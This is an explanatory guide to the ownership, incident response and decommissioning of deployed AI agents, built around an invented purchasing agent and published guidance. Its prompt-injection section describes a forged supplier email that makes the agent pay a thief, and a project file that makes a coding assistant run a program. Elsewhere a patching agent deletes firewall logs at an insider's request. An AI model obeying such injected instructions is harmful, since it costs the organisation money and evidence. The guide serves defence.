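# Ownership, incident response and decommissioning for deployed AI agents

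## What is a deployed AI agent made of, and why does it need an owner and a plan?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human intervention. While a chatbot drafts a letter for a person to send, an agent can send the letter, change a record or place an order itself. To do this, it needs its own access to an organisation's mail, money, code or records. Someone therefore has to be responsible for the agent while it runs, and responders need a plan in case an outsider takes control of it or it does harm unprompted. The organisation also needs a way to decommission the agent, which means retiring it in a planned and verified way. This is harder than it sounds because an agent is rarely one program on one machine.

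### The parts of an agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a May 2026 publication by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, describes a typical agent as a large language model (LLM) together with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. According to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), the system plans, selects a tool, executes the call and updates its stored state, then repeats this loop until it reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

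In an invented example, Joan Pritchard runs purchasing at a firm that makes pumps, and the firm has given her an agent that reads suppliers' mail, places orders and pays invoices of up to €500. The model is a commercial LLM on its provider's servers. The instructions are a page of standing text that sets out the task, restricts the agent to approved suppliers and requires Pritchard's approval for anything above €500. The tools are functions that turn the model's output into action, such as sending a mail or creating an order. The triggers, which start the agent without anyone asking, are the arrival of a supplier's mail and a timer in the firm's cloud account that starts a payment run at two each morning.

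The agent also has a memory, where it keeps notes on suppliers between runs, and two sub-agents that do parts of its work. The lookup sub-agent searches catalogues and the web for prices. The payment sub-agent matches an invoice to its order and submits the payment. Pritchard's agent has only these two, but some systems create new sub-agents as they run, so the number running can differ from the number in the design. Separate logs record what the agent and its sub-agents do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that tools may operate outside the agent's monitoring boundary, and here the order system and the payment service each keep their own log.

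### Tokens and delegation

The remaining part is the agent's credentials, which are anything it presents to prove its identity or authority. A crude method is to give the software a person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, lists the problems with this: the software has to store the password, it gets far more access than it needs, and the person cannot cut off one application without changing the password for all of them.

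OAuth replaces the password with tokens. An access token is a string that grants defined access for a limited time, and the service that holds the data accepts it in place of a login. When the access token expires, the software gets a new one by sending a refresh token, which goes only to the authorization server, the system that issues tokens. So once Pritchard has clicked "allow", the agent can keep opening her mailbox while she is asleep. Software can also hold authority that belongs to no user. Under what Hardt calls the client credentials grant, it identifies itself with its own secret and receives access that someone arranged in advance.

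Authority can also pass from one system to another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes how software trades one token for another that suits the next system, through either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the receiving system cannot tell the software from the person. With delegation, the software keeps its own identity and acts openly on the person's behalf. The difference will matter to investigators because it determines whether the payment service's log shows that Pritchard paid an invoice or that an agent paid it for her. The sequence from Pritchard to the purchasing agent to the payment sub-agent is a delegation chain.

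Jones and colleagues note that a token exchange is a single event and does not closely tie the new token to the old one. In some systems, cancelling a token also cancels the tokens derived from it, but the protocol does not generally require this.

### What the purchasing agent holds

The agent and its sub-agents have five credentials, which sit in a secrets vault in the firm's cloud account.

| Credential | Used by | What it opens | Whose authority |
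|---|---|---|---|
| Mail grant (access and refresh tokens) | Main agent | Pritchard's mailbox | Pritchard's, by her consent |
| Order secret | Main agent | The order system | The agent's own |
| Payment token, with a refresh token | Payment sub-agent | The payment service, up to €500 an invoice | Pritchard's, passed on by token exchange |
| Catalogue key | Lookup sub-agent | A supplier-catalogue service | The firm's account |
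| Model key | All three agents | The model provider's service | The firm's account |

Information builds up in four kinds of store.

| Store | Contents | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier memory | Contacts, bank details, delivery habits, Pritchard's past decisions | A database at an outside vendor |
| Mail index | Old supplier mail and contracts, converted into numbers for searching (embeddings) | A hosted search service |
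| Workspace | Downloaded invoices, drafts, notes the agent writes for its own use | The firm's server, beside the agent's code |
| Logs | Prompts, tool calls, orders, payments | The agent's server, the order system, the payment service and the model provider |

The agent depends on the services in these tables and on the firm's identity provider, which checks logins and issues the mail tokens. People also depend on the agent. The warehouse uses the delivery dates the agent enters to plan its space, and the finance department uses the agent's list of paid invoices to close the books each month.

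### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. An attacker can type it in directly or plant it in a web page, document or email that the agent later reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant that can browse the web and run commands. A user asks it to set up a popular software project. The project's description file contains a line telling the AI to download and run a program, and the assistant may do so.

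Any email sent to Pritchard's agent could carry an attack. For example, someone posing as a supplier might write that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the assistant should update its records. The agent is vulnerable because the model receives its instructions and the email as text in the same input. Filters and clear separators help, but Dehghantanha's review finds them not yet reliable. It assumes, as a rule for designers rather than a measured success rate, that the model may obey any malicious instruction that reaches it. This assumption rightly directs attention to the credentials and data stores the agent can reach, since the harm an injected instruction can do depends on them.

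### What the usual measures leave in place

Suppose the forged mail works. The agent stores the false bank details and pays two invoices to a thief. The IT department might respond as it would to a compromised employee or laptop.

It could disable Pritchard's account. Microsoft's instructions for Entra ID, its identity service, list disabling the account, revoking the refresh tokens and disabling the user's devices as separate steps. Even after all three, an access token normally works until it expires, by default an hour after issue. *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, says that nobody can revoke these access tokens, although Microsoft describes a newer mechanism that cuts them off sooner in applications that support it. The mail grant therefore stops working fairly soon. The order secret still works, because it was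 never Pritchard's. The payment token may keep working too, since Jones and colleagues allow a refresh token where software must keep running after the original credential has lapsed, as with a payment run at two in the morning.

Changing her password would achieve less. Proofpoint, a security vendor, demonstrated this with a malicious application that had gained access through a user's account. After the password change, some of the application's tokens and its own secret still worked, and its permissions remained active. The demonstration also promoted Proofpoint's own tool, but the result is what one would expect from OAuth's design, since the application never presents the password. In September 2026, IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, warned about attackers who trick people into approving malicious applications, and it likewise advised that the victim has to invalidate the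 token.

Reimaging the server (wiping it and reinstalling its software) clears the workspace and whatever was running, but not the vault, the timer, the supplier memory or the mail index. Dehghantanha's table of where different attacks on agents persist includes the search index, the memory, the token and the connections between agents. In Pritchard's case, the rebuilt agent would start at two o'clock, read the thief's bank details from its memory and pay him again.

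A thief who has copied a token does not need the server. In August 2025 attackers stole tokens from Drift, which CyberScoop describes as a third-party AI chat agent for sales, and used them to take data from its customers' accounts at Salesforce, a supplier of customer databases. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Rebuilding a customer's own machines would not have cancelled any of those tokens.

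Deleting the agent's code is similarly incomplete. The order system still accepts the order secret and the payment service still accepts the refresh token, so anyone with a copy can use them. The supplier memory stays with the vendor, where the next agent connected to it can use it. The warehouse stops receiving delivery dates and may not learn why for a week.

To end the agent's authority, somebody has to cancel each credential where it was issued. To end the influence of the false bank details, somebody has to find every store that holds them. Nobody can do this quickly without a current inventory. The agent therefore needs a sponsor, the named person who answers for its purpose, access and continued existence, and a technical owner, who configures it, manages its credentials and can stop it. Here Pritchard is the sponsor and an engineer in the IT department is the technical owner. The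 agent also needs a plan, so that nobody has to work out at two in the morning which of five credentials to cancel first.

### Three kinds of incident and the ordinary response cycle

In a hijack, an outsider makes an agent serve the outsider's ends, as with the forged supplier mail. In a runaway, the agent exceeds its intended limits without an attacker directing it. For example, Pritchard's agent might misread a catalogue that has switched from single valves to boxes of fifty, and reorder every night. In a delegation chain compromise, an attacker gains control of a credential or an agent at any point in the chain and uses the authority passed down it, as in the Drift thefts. One incident can lead to another, since a hijacked agent may give away its tokens.

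Most organisations already have some procedure for security incidents. A common reference is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Special Publication 800-61, now in its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It groups the work under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which means setting policy and roles, understanding the risks and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself, in which people find and analyse the incident, contain it, remove its cause and restore what it damaged. Lessons from every function feed back into the others as they arise. The 2012 edition described a cycle of four phases (preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; post-incident activity), which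 suited a time when incidents were rare and usually over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new edition leaves technical details to other documents because those details change too often. It also suggests playbooks, which are written procedures that give people concrete steps for a particular scenario.

This framework covers a runaway agent less clearly than a hijacked one. Nelson and colleagues use a definition of an incident from US federal law, which covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority" and violations of law, security policy or acceptable-use policy. Every example they list involves an attacker. An agent that orders ten thousand valves with a valid secret has arguably acted with authority, so the clearest ground for calling the event an incident is that it broke a policy, which someone must have written beforehand.

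### The six agencies' guidance

The closest thing to an official position on agents is the May 2026 guidance. Alongside the Australian Cyber Security Centre, its authors are CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and for organisations that build agents as well as those that run them. It sorts the risks into five categories, each with a scenario:

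- Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. In the scenario, a firm gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, mail and contracts and never reviews it. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its privileges and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted identity did everything.
- Design and configuration risks include permissions that the system checks only at start-up. A customer-support agent goes on relying on old approvals after an attacker has taken over one of its components.
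- Behaviour risks cover agents that act unexpectedly or that people can exploit. An insider asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them.
- Structural risks arise from the connections between agents and tools, through which one faulty output can spread.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a wrong payment and nobody can establish which of them, or which design choice, caused it.

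These categories describe where danger comes from, so they do not match the three kinds of incident. The forged supplier mail involves at least two of the categories, privilege and behaviour.

The agencies generally advise handling agents within existing security frameworks instead of building a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats, so least privilege (giving each account only the access its task requires), identity management, monitoring and incident response all still apply. That seems right as a starting point, and Pritchard's case supports it, since most of what went wrong there involved credentials and records. The agencies add that governance designed for people does not always apply well to autonomous agents.

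They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations already go beyond this advice, and the same document notes in its opening that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Pritchard's agent probably goes beyond it too, because it reads confidential mail and sends money that may be hard to recover. Its limit of €500 per invoice restricts the loss from a single mistake, but two hundred mistakes could still lose up to €100,000.

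The scenarios are hypothetical, and the agencies report no trials of the controls they recommend. They concede that methods for evaluating agent security are still immature. Their recommendations cover designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, but include no section on retiring them. They tell organisations to assign responsibility for an agent's errors clearly, but don't specify which person or role should be responsible.

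## Who should own an agent, and what happens when the owner leaves?

The six agencies leave each organisation to decide who answers for an agent's errors. Pritchard's firm has six plausible candidates: the employee the agent acts for, a business sponsor, the engineer who configures the agent, the team that runs the firm's cloud and identity systems, the chief information security officer (CISO), and the company that supplies the model. None of them has enough knowledge and control to do the job alone.

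### Six candidates

The employee sees the agent's work every day. Pritchard would probably be the first to notice if it ordered valves by the box, and she can withdraw its access to her mailbox. But many agents serve a whole department or no particular person, and an employee may have had no say in which tools the firm gave the agent. Pritchard also benefits from generous access. Her invoices get paid faster if the €500 limit goes up, so she is a poor sole judge of where to set it.

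A business sponsor can say what the agent is for and whether the firm still needs it. The sponsor may be the same employee, as here, or the head of the department that benefits. Sponsors usually lack technical knowledge. For example, someone who runs purchasing is unlikely to know that the payment sub-agent has its own refresh token.

The technical owner does know this, and can replace the token or switch off the two o'clock timer. But they are less able to judge whether the warehouse still needs the delivery dates, or whether a cheaper supplier is worth the risk of changing suppliers.

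The platform team can see and disable every agent that runs on its systems, so it is well placed to keep the registry and respond to incidents at night. But if it owned every agent in the firm, it would have to judge the purpose of hundreds of programs it doesn't use. The CISO should set the rules and be able to overrule a sponsor, but a CISO who also sponsored the agents would be reviewing their own decisions.

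The outside provider can correct weaknesses in the model that the firm cannot. But it did not decide to let the agent spend money, and it doesn't know the suppliers. A firm also can't count on customers or courts to accept that the provider is to blame. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) cites an airline whose chatbot misdescribed its bereavement policy. A customer sued, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and made it pay $812.02.

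The usual answer is to split ownership between a sponsor and a technical owner, with others in support. Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* recommends this split, which lets the person with the relevant knowledge make each decision. It also prevents the person who wants the agent to have more access from simply granting it, and keeps an attacker who takes over the sponsor's account from gaining control of the agent's credentials. The drawback is delay, since the person who sees a problem may need someone else to fix it.

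For the purchasing agent, the roles could look like this:

| Role | Who | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Employee the agent acts for | Pritchard | Her own approvals, and reporting odd behaviour |
| Sponsor | Pritchard | Purpose, spending limit, access, whether the agent continues |
| Deputy sponsor | A senior buyer | The same decisions when Pritchard is away |
| Technical owner | An engineer in the IT department | Configuration, credentials, a working stop control |
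| Platform team | Cloud and identity staff | The registry, logs, disabling an agent on request |
| Security chief | The CISO | Rules for all agents, and settling disputes over risk |
| Outside provider | The model company | The model's security and its documented weaknesses |

Pritchard appears twice, which is reasonable for an agent this small. If the firm wants to raise the limit to €5,000, someone in finance should approve the change, because Pritchard has an interest in it.

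### What ownership requires in practice

An agent's sponsor needs to know its scope, have the power to narrow that scope or stop the agent, and have a deputy and a date for reviewing the agent. Listing the sponsor's name in a register does little without these.

Knowing the scope means knowing both what the agent is allowed to do and what it is able to do, which often differ. Pritchard's instructions restrict the agent to approved suppliers. But if the order system accepts any supplier from anyone who presents the order secret, the restriction depends entirely on the model following its instructions. A sponsor who has read only the instructions would overestimate how limited the agent is. The engineer should therefore give her a plain list of the five credentials and what each one gives access to, and update it whenever the access changes.

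Disabling one account doesn't cancel all five of those credentials, so the power to stop an agent needs checking against each of them. Stopping the purchasing agent fully means halting its timer and its processes as well as blocking its access. The engineer should build one control that does all of this, and Pritchard should test it once at a quiet time to see whether orders stop. The incident plan should cover who else may use it in an emergency. Day to day, it is more useful to be able to narrow the agent's access than to stop it altogether. If Pritchard doubts the agent's handling of payments, she should be able to have its payment token withdrawn while it continues to look up prices.

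A deputy covers holidays and illness, and keeps the knowledge in the firm if Pritchard resigns. If the firm names a whole department instead, every member can assume that someone else is looking after the agent, although the agent would still have an owner after any one person resigned.

At the review date, someone must decide whether the agent should continue. CoSAI recommends that organisations record how autonomous each agent is, and that they review this classification every quarter for agents that work within set limits or with more freedom. It offers no evidence that quarterly is the right interval, but agents acquire tools and data quickly enough that an annual review would miss a good deal. At each review, Pritchard should have to explain why the agent still needs each credential. If she doesn't answer, the safer default is for the agent's access to lapse.

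### The moral crumple zone

A named owner may also be a convenient person to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people can wrongly assign responsibility for an action to a human who had limited control over an automated system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame and the technological system keeps its reputation, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers who work in industry. Elish developed the concept from several high-profile accidents and the press coverage of them, which show that this can happen but not how often.

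Pritchard's job fits the description well. Suppose the agent prepares a €4,000 payment using the thief's bank details from its supplier memory. Because the payment is above €500, the agent asks her to approve it. The screen shows the supplier's name, the order number and the amount, all correct. She approves it, as she has approved the last two hundred. The log records that Pritchard authorised the payment, although the false bank details were in a database that the screen didn't display. If she is also the agent's sponsor, her employer has a second reason to hold her responsible.

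Singapore has published the most direct official reply to this kind of objection, though the reply doesn't fully resolve it. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued a governance framework for agentic AI, and one of the main recommendations is to "make humans meaningfully accountable". IMDA accepts that autonomy complicates the usual ways of assigning responsibility, which assume fixed workflows, and that accountability becomes diffuse when many parties are involved with an agent. It advises organisations to define each party's responsibilities, both internally and with vendors, and to be ready to revise them as the technology changes.

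*Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the international law firm CMS, reports that the framework links agents to a human user or department that authorises what they do. Under the framework, organisations should also clarify how they divide risk and obligations with outside parties such as model developers. *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*, a summary by Human Resources Online, lists human approval at significant checkpoints, audits of whether those approvals are effective, and automated monitoring.

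The audit is the best part of this reply. An auditor could put a few test invoices with altered bank details among those awaiting Pritchard's approval and count how many she stops. If she approves most of them, the firm knows its safeguard doesn't work and should redesign the screen. It would then be hard to blame her for a later loss.

However, under the framework, organisations and humans also remain accountable for their agents' decisions and actions, and accountability alone gives nobody control over an agent. A firm could write Pritchard's name into a policy, change nothing else and claim to have followed the framework. Elish's objection therefore seems right about owners who are merely named in a policy, but it is much weaker where the owner knows the agent's scope, can stop the agent and has time to review it.

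Limiting what a sponsor answers for would also help. Pritchard can fairly answer for keeping an agent the firm no longer needs, asking for too high a limit or ignoring a warning, but not for the model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in an email. Removing her name altogether would be worse, because nobody could then cancel the agent's access when the next forged invoice arrived.

### Dividing responsibility with outside companies

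If the sponsor isn't accountable for the model's weaknesses, someone else must be. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, approved its shared-responsibility framework in May 2026. The framework divides an AI system into five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider), breaks these into components and assigns exactly one accountable party to each component. CoSAI wants to prevent the familiar argument after an incident in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer and the application team blames the model's limits.

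CoSAI illustrates this with a customer-service chatbot that exposes personal data from a connected database after a prompt injection. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for isolating its customers' systems from each other. The application developer should have checked inputs and restricted the chatbot's access to data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot should have classified the data, decided what the chatbot could reach and maintained an incident procedure.

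Under this scheme, the pump firm bears most of the responsibility for the forged supplier email. The model provider should have documented that its model may follow instructions in an email. But if the firm's own engineers built the agent, the firm is also the application developer, and it allowed an unverified email to change a supplier's bank details. As the deployer, it also allowed payments to new bank details without a second check. This seems fair, because a firm that can't correct the model can still put a check in front of the payment service.

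CoSAI's scheme is less clear about agents with more autonomy. It grades agents from L0, which only provide information, to L5, which make decisions across several domains, with people reviewing those decisions afterwards. At L0 and L1, the user or the organisation is primarily accountable for what the agent does. At L2 and L3, where people approve plans or actively supervise, accountability for the agent's behaviour moves to the application developer. At L4 and L5, the developer shares it with the supplier of the agent platform, while the organisation remains accountable for setting boundaries and for the means of intervention. This shared accountability conflicts with CoSAI's rule that each activity has one accountable party.

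The levels also don't fit real agents neatly. Pritchard's agent operates at about L4 for a €400 invoice, which it pays by itself, and at L2 for a €600 invoice, which she has to approve. It would be odd if accountability moved from one company to another when an invoice crossed €500. Accountability also doesn't move unless the other company agrees. CoSAI recognises this at L5, where it advises organisations to require contract terms covering the agent's decisions. The same advice makes sense at lower levels, because a supplier that has signed nothing has little reason to accept a share of the loss.

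CoSAI's table for different kinds of cloud service doesn't settle the matter either. It labels every layer "provider-managed" on the provider's side, even where it labels the customer's side "customer-owned", which CoSAI defines as full accountability for the customer. The framework is more useful as a list of questions for negotiating a contract than as a way to decide who pays. CoSAI provides worked examples and an implementation plan, but no results from organisations that have used the framework.

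The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also distinguishes between a system's provider and its deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. One company can be both. If Pritchard's firm bought the purchasing agent ready-made, the seller would be the provider and the firm the deployer. If the firm's engineers built it around a commercial model for their own use, the firm would probably be the provider as well. The model company would have separate duties under the Act as a supplier of general-purpose models.

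Most of the detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before release. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it presents a risk. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This last duty addresses Elish's concern better than a general statement about human accountability does, because it requires the deployer to give the overseer actual authority.

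An agent that buys valves from other companies probably isn't high-risk, so the Act's high-risk rules wouldn't require the firm to appoint anyone to oversee it. That could change if the firm set the agent to rank job applicants. A company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, even if it bought the system. This is another reason for a sponsor to record what an agent is for.

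None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

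### Sponsors and owners in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft has built the split between sponsor and technical owner into Entra Agent ID, its system for giving agents their own accounts, which is now generally available. The documentation describes in unusual detail how ownership might work in software, but it covers what the product should do and reports no test of whether sponsors do their job.

Every new agent identity and every blueprint, which is a template for creating agent identities, must have at least one sponsor. An owner is optional. According to Microsoft, a sponsor can be a person or certain kinds of group, and an agent identity can have up to 100 sponsors, at most five of them groups. An owner can be a person or another piece of software, but not a group. An agent can therefore have a human sponsor but no human, other than administrators, who can change its credentials. An optional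 manager can request access for an agent's user account but can't modify or delete the agent.

Sponsors and owners have different powers:

| Action | Sponsor | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the agent's identity | Yes | Yes |
| Re-enable it | No | Yes |
| Delete it reversibly | Yes | Yes |
| Restore it, or delete it permanently | No | Yes |
| Change credentials and settings | No | Yes |
| Change the sponsors | Yes | Yes |
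| Request access on its behalf | Yes | Yes |

The written rule on re-enabling agents is recent. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a page from an independent site that tracks Microsoft's documentation, shows that the text changed on 4 September. The earlier text listed both enabling and disabling agents among the sponsor's powers. The new text lists only disabling, and tells sponsors to ask an owner or administrator to reverse a mistake. Microsoft's governance overview still says sponsors can enable agents, so an organisation should check what its own system allows before writing the rule into a procedure.

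The newer rule is sensible because the sponsor can stop an agent alone but needs a technical colleague to restart it. Stopping an agent by mistake usually wastes a few hours of work, while restarting a hijacked agent too early could allow another round of payments. Narrowing an agent's permissions is harder for the sponsor. She can't edit its settings, so she has to ask an owner to remove a permission or wait for it to expire.

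Some permissions expire automatically. Entra can grant access through an access package, a bundle of permissions that someone requests and an approver grants, often until a fixed date. Microsoft says the sponsor receives a notice as this date approaches and can request an extension, which may need new approval. If she does nothing, the agent loses the access. An inattentive sponsor would then cause a noticeable outage rather than leave access open without anyone realizing. This works only for access granted through a package with an end date. The purchasing agent's order secret and catalogue key come from other systems and would keep working.

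The default for assigning sponsors is a weaker part of the design. When a person creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Microsoft makes that person the sponsor. Simform, a software consultancy that sells help with Microsoft's agent tools, points out that this is usually the employee who built the agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building product. Simform found no documented setting for changing this default. A trainee who builds an experimental agent could therefore become accountable for it without having decided anything about its purpose or access. Naming the sponsor should be an explicit step before an agent gets access to anything important.

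### When the sponsor leaves

Suppose Pritchard resigns. Microsoft's governance overview says that when a sponsor leaves the organisation, sponsorship of her agents passes automatically to her manager, so that a human is always accountable. Microsoft's more detailed instructions make this less certain, because they list "Transfer agent identity sponsorships to manager" as a task that an administrator can select when setting up a lifecycle workflow (an automated procedure for people who change jobs or leave). Another page of the documentation says that the departing user must have a manager on record.

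Simform concludes that agents transfer to a departing employee's manager only if someone has set up the workflow and filled in the manager field. Otherwise the agents keep running under the former employee's name. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* contradicts this, stating that the agents transfer to the manager even without a workflow. In that case nobody receives an alert, and in Microsoft's words "no human actively knows they are now responsible".

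The documents don't resolve this, so an organisation can find out more reliably by testing it. It could create a harmless agent, make a test account its sponsor, remove the account and see whose name appears. It should repeat the test with an account that has no manager. Neither reading is reassuring for Pritchard's agent. Her manager is the operations director, who may never have heard of the agent. If the director leaves next, the agent could pass to someone who knows even less about it. The sponsor field would be filled each time, but the agent would still have no effective sponsor.

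A sponsor's change of job within the firm needs as much care as a departure. According to the overview, sponsorship transfers automatically when a sponsor leaves the organisation. If Pritchard moved to the sales department, she would still be an employee with a working account, so the firm would need a workflow for people who change roles.

*Control 2.26*, part of a community-written governance framework for financial firms, builds on Microsoft's automatic transfer by adding notices to the manager and any co-sponsors, a task to reassign the agent and a way to escalate the matter to the firm's AI governance lead. This is better than the transfer alone because it requires somebody to act. The new sponsor should explicitly accept the role after reading the agent's registry entry, and the firm should suspend the agent's riskier access if nobody has accepted within a few days.

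A technical owner who configured the purchasing agent may have seen or copied its order secret. When that person leaves, the firm should replace the credentials they could read, confirm that the stop control still works and appoint a successor. In Entra, the sponsor can disable an agent that has no other owner, but only an administrator can re-enable it.

### The registry

Responders rely on the agent registry, a record of every agent an organisation runs, with its owner, access, dependencies and status. An identity service supplies part of this record. Microsoft says the list in Entra shows each agent's name, creation date, status, blueprint, owners, sponsors, permissions and sign-in records. Users don't need an administrator's role to view it.

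A responder needs more than this, since an agent's authority extends beyond one identity service. An entry for the purchasing agent might read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Buys parts from approved suppliers; pays invoices up to €500 without approval |
| People | Pritchard (sponsor), senior buyer (deputy), IT engineer (technical owner) |
| Next review | 15 January 2027 |
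| Parts | Main agent, lookup sub-agent, payment sub-agent |
| Triggers | Supplier mail; payment run at 02:00 |
| Credentials | Mail grant, order secret, payment token, catalogue key, model key; who issued each and how to cancel it |
| Stores | Supplier memory, mail index, workspace, logs; where each one is |
| Dependents | Warehouse (delivery dates), finance (paid invoices) |
| Status | Active |

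The registry should record where each agent's credential is stored and how to cancel it, but not the credential itself. Otherwise, anyone who could read the registry could use every agent in it.

Registries go out of date, so someone has to compare them with what is running. This takes several sources, because any single source can miss some agents. The platform team can check the registry against identity and sign-in records, secrets in the vault and scheduled jobs in the cloud account. CoSAI also suggests monitoring network traffic for calls to AI services and tracking each department's spending on AI subscriptions. An invoice from a model provider can reveal an agent that is missing from the identity system.

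The comparison should run in both directions. If a running agent has no entry, the firm should assign it an owner or shut it down. An entry with no running agent may belong to a retired agent whose credentials still work, or to one that runs only at the end of the quarter. The firm should also check entries for missing details. If the engineer gave the lookup sub-agent a new tool in March, the agent's entry may not include that tool.

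Automatic registration reduces some of this work. According to Simform, Copilot Studio has required an Entra identity for every new agent since July 2026, and creates it when someone first builds the agent. Older agents can keep their previous kind of account, though Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* reproduces a Microsoft notice that automatic migration began in September. An agent can be registered without anyone having reviewed it. Simform notes that an abandoned draft keeps its identity until someone deletes it, and that nobody is responsible for doing so by default.

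An organisation can also refuse access to unregistered agents. Entra's Conditional Access, which applies rules when an account requests a token, can block every agent identity except those on an approved list. Microsoft provides a report-only mode for testing a policy before it takes effect. This is worth using because leaving a legitimate agent off the list would otherwise stop someone's work.

The block has gaps, however. According to Entra Diff's summary of the documentation, policies that target agent identities don't apply when an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user, because Entra treats the user as the subject of the request. The block therefore might not cover Pritchard's mail grant. Simform adds that the policies apply to Copilot Studio agents only when they run in Microsoft Teams, so a customer-facing agent on a website wouldn't be covered. The block also doesn't affect the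 order system, which checks for a valid secret and doesn't consult the registry.

Blocking agents too broadly can also make them harder to track. Microsoft warns that a global block may push teams towards ordinary application accounts, which are less transparent than agent identities. A team whose agent is blocked can move it to an old application account within days, and the records will no longer show it as an agent. The firm can reduce this temptation by making registration quick and by requiring it for things that every agent needs. If the vault releases the model key only to registered agents, a team that skips registration has to find another model and another way to pay for it.

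### Finding and dealing with orphaned agents

An orphaned agent still exists or still has access, but has no current owner. In the simplest case, its sponsor field is empty or names a former employee. Comparing sponsor fields with personnel records will find these agents. It won't find an agent whose listed sponsor moved to another department, or one that passed to a director who has never opened the notice. To find those, someone has to ask the sponsor to confirm, by name and by a set date, that the agent is theirs and that they still need it.

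Entra Diff describes preview features in Entra that would help, including periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors. A separate preview policy, which administrators have to switch on, notifies the owners after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455. This should catch abandoned experiments, and Microsoft warns that dormant agents can keep their access long after their purpose has ended. But the policy would miss the purchasing agent, which would go on making a payment run every night after Pritchard left. Inactivity is a poor test of whether an agent needs attention, because an agent without an owner can do more damage if it is still running than if it is dormant.

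It is hard to say how common orphaned agents are. Simform quotes Microsoft's announcement that Agent 365, its product for managing agents, held nearly 40 million registered agents across tens of thousands of companies two months after launch. This vendor's count of its own product excludes unregistered agents and doesn't show what share of the registered ones lack a working sponsor. Simform also cites McKinsey's 2026 survey, in which 22% of organisations with revenue below $1 billion were scaling agents in at least one function, against 40% of larger ones. These figures measure adoption and don't show whether the agents have owners.

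A survey about unknown agents would miss those still undiscovered, because respondents can only report agents that someone has found. Its percentage would mean little without the sample, the exact question and the sponsor's name, particularly if the sponsor sells software for finding agents. For example, "Have you ever found an agent you didn't know about?" could produce an alarming figure even if each firm had found only one and dealt with it the same day. A firm will learn more about its own position from one careful reconciliation.

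Once the platform team finds an orphan, it should limit what the agent can do before looking for a new owner. An orphan that pays invoices should lose its payment access the same day, while one that summarises public news can wait a week. Disabling the identity in Microsoft Entra is quick and reversible, and administrators can do it for a single agent, for every agent from one blueprint or for the whole organisation. For the purchasing agent, the engineer would also pause the timer and suspend the order secret and the payment token in the systems that accept them.

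Quarantine should leave the agent's memory, files and logs in place, because deleting them would destroy the best evidence of what the agent was for, and perhaps of harm it did. The team also has to warn the people who depend on the agent. If warehouse staff hear on Monday that the agent will stop providing delivery dates, they can plan by hand for a week. Complaints are useful too, because someone who complains that the agent has stopped is a good candidate to sponsor it, or at least knows who should.

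The firm then needs a deadline for deciding, perhaps 14 days, so that agents don't stay in quarantine indefinitely. If a department still needs the agent, it proposes a sponsor, who reviews the purpose, the limits and each credential before accepting. Changing the name in the registry isn't enough, because the mail grant and the payment token still carry Pritchard's authority. The engineer has to cancel them, and the new sponsor has to approve access in their own name. Otherwise, the agent may go on paying invoices on the authority of someone who left in September. The new sponsor should also check the supplier memory, which contains Pritchard's past decisions and may contain false bank details that nobody has found.

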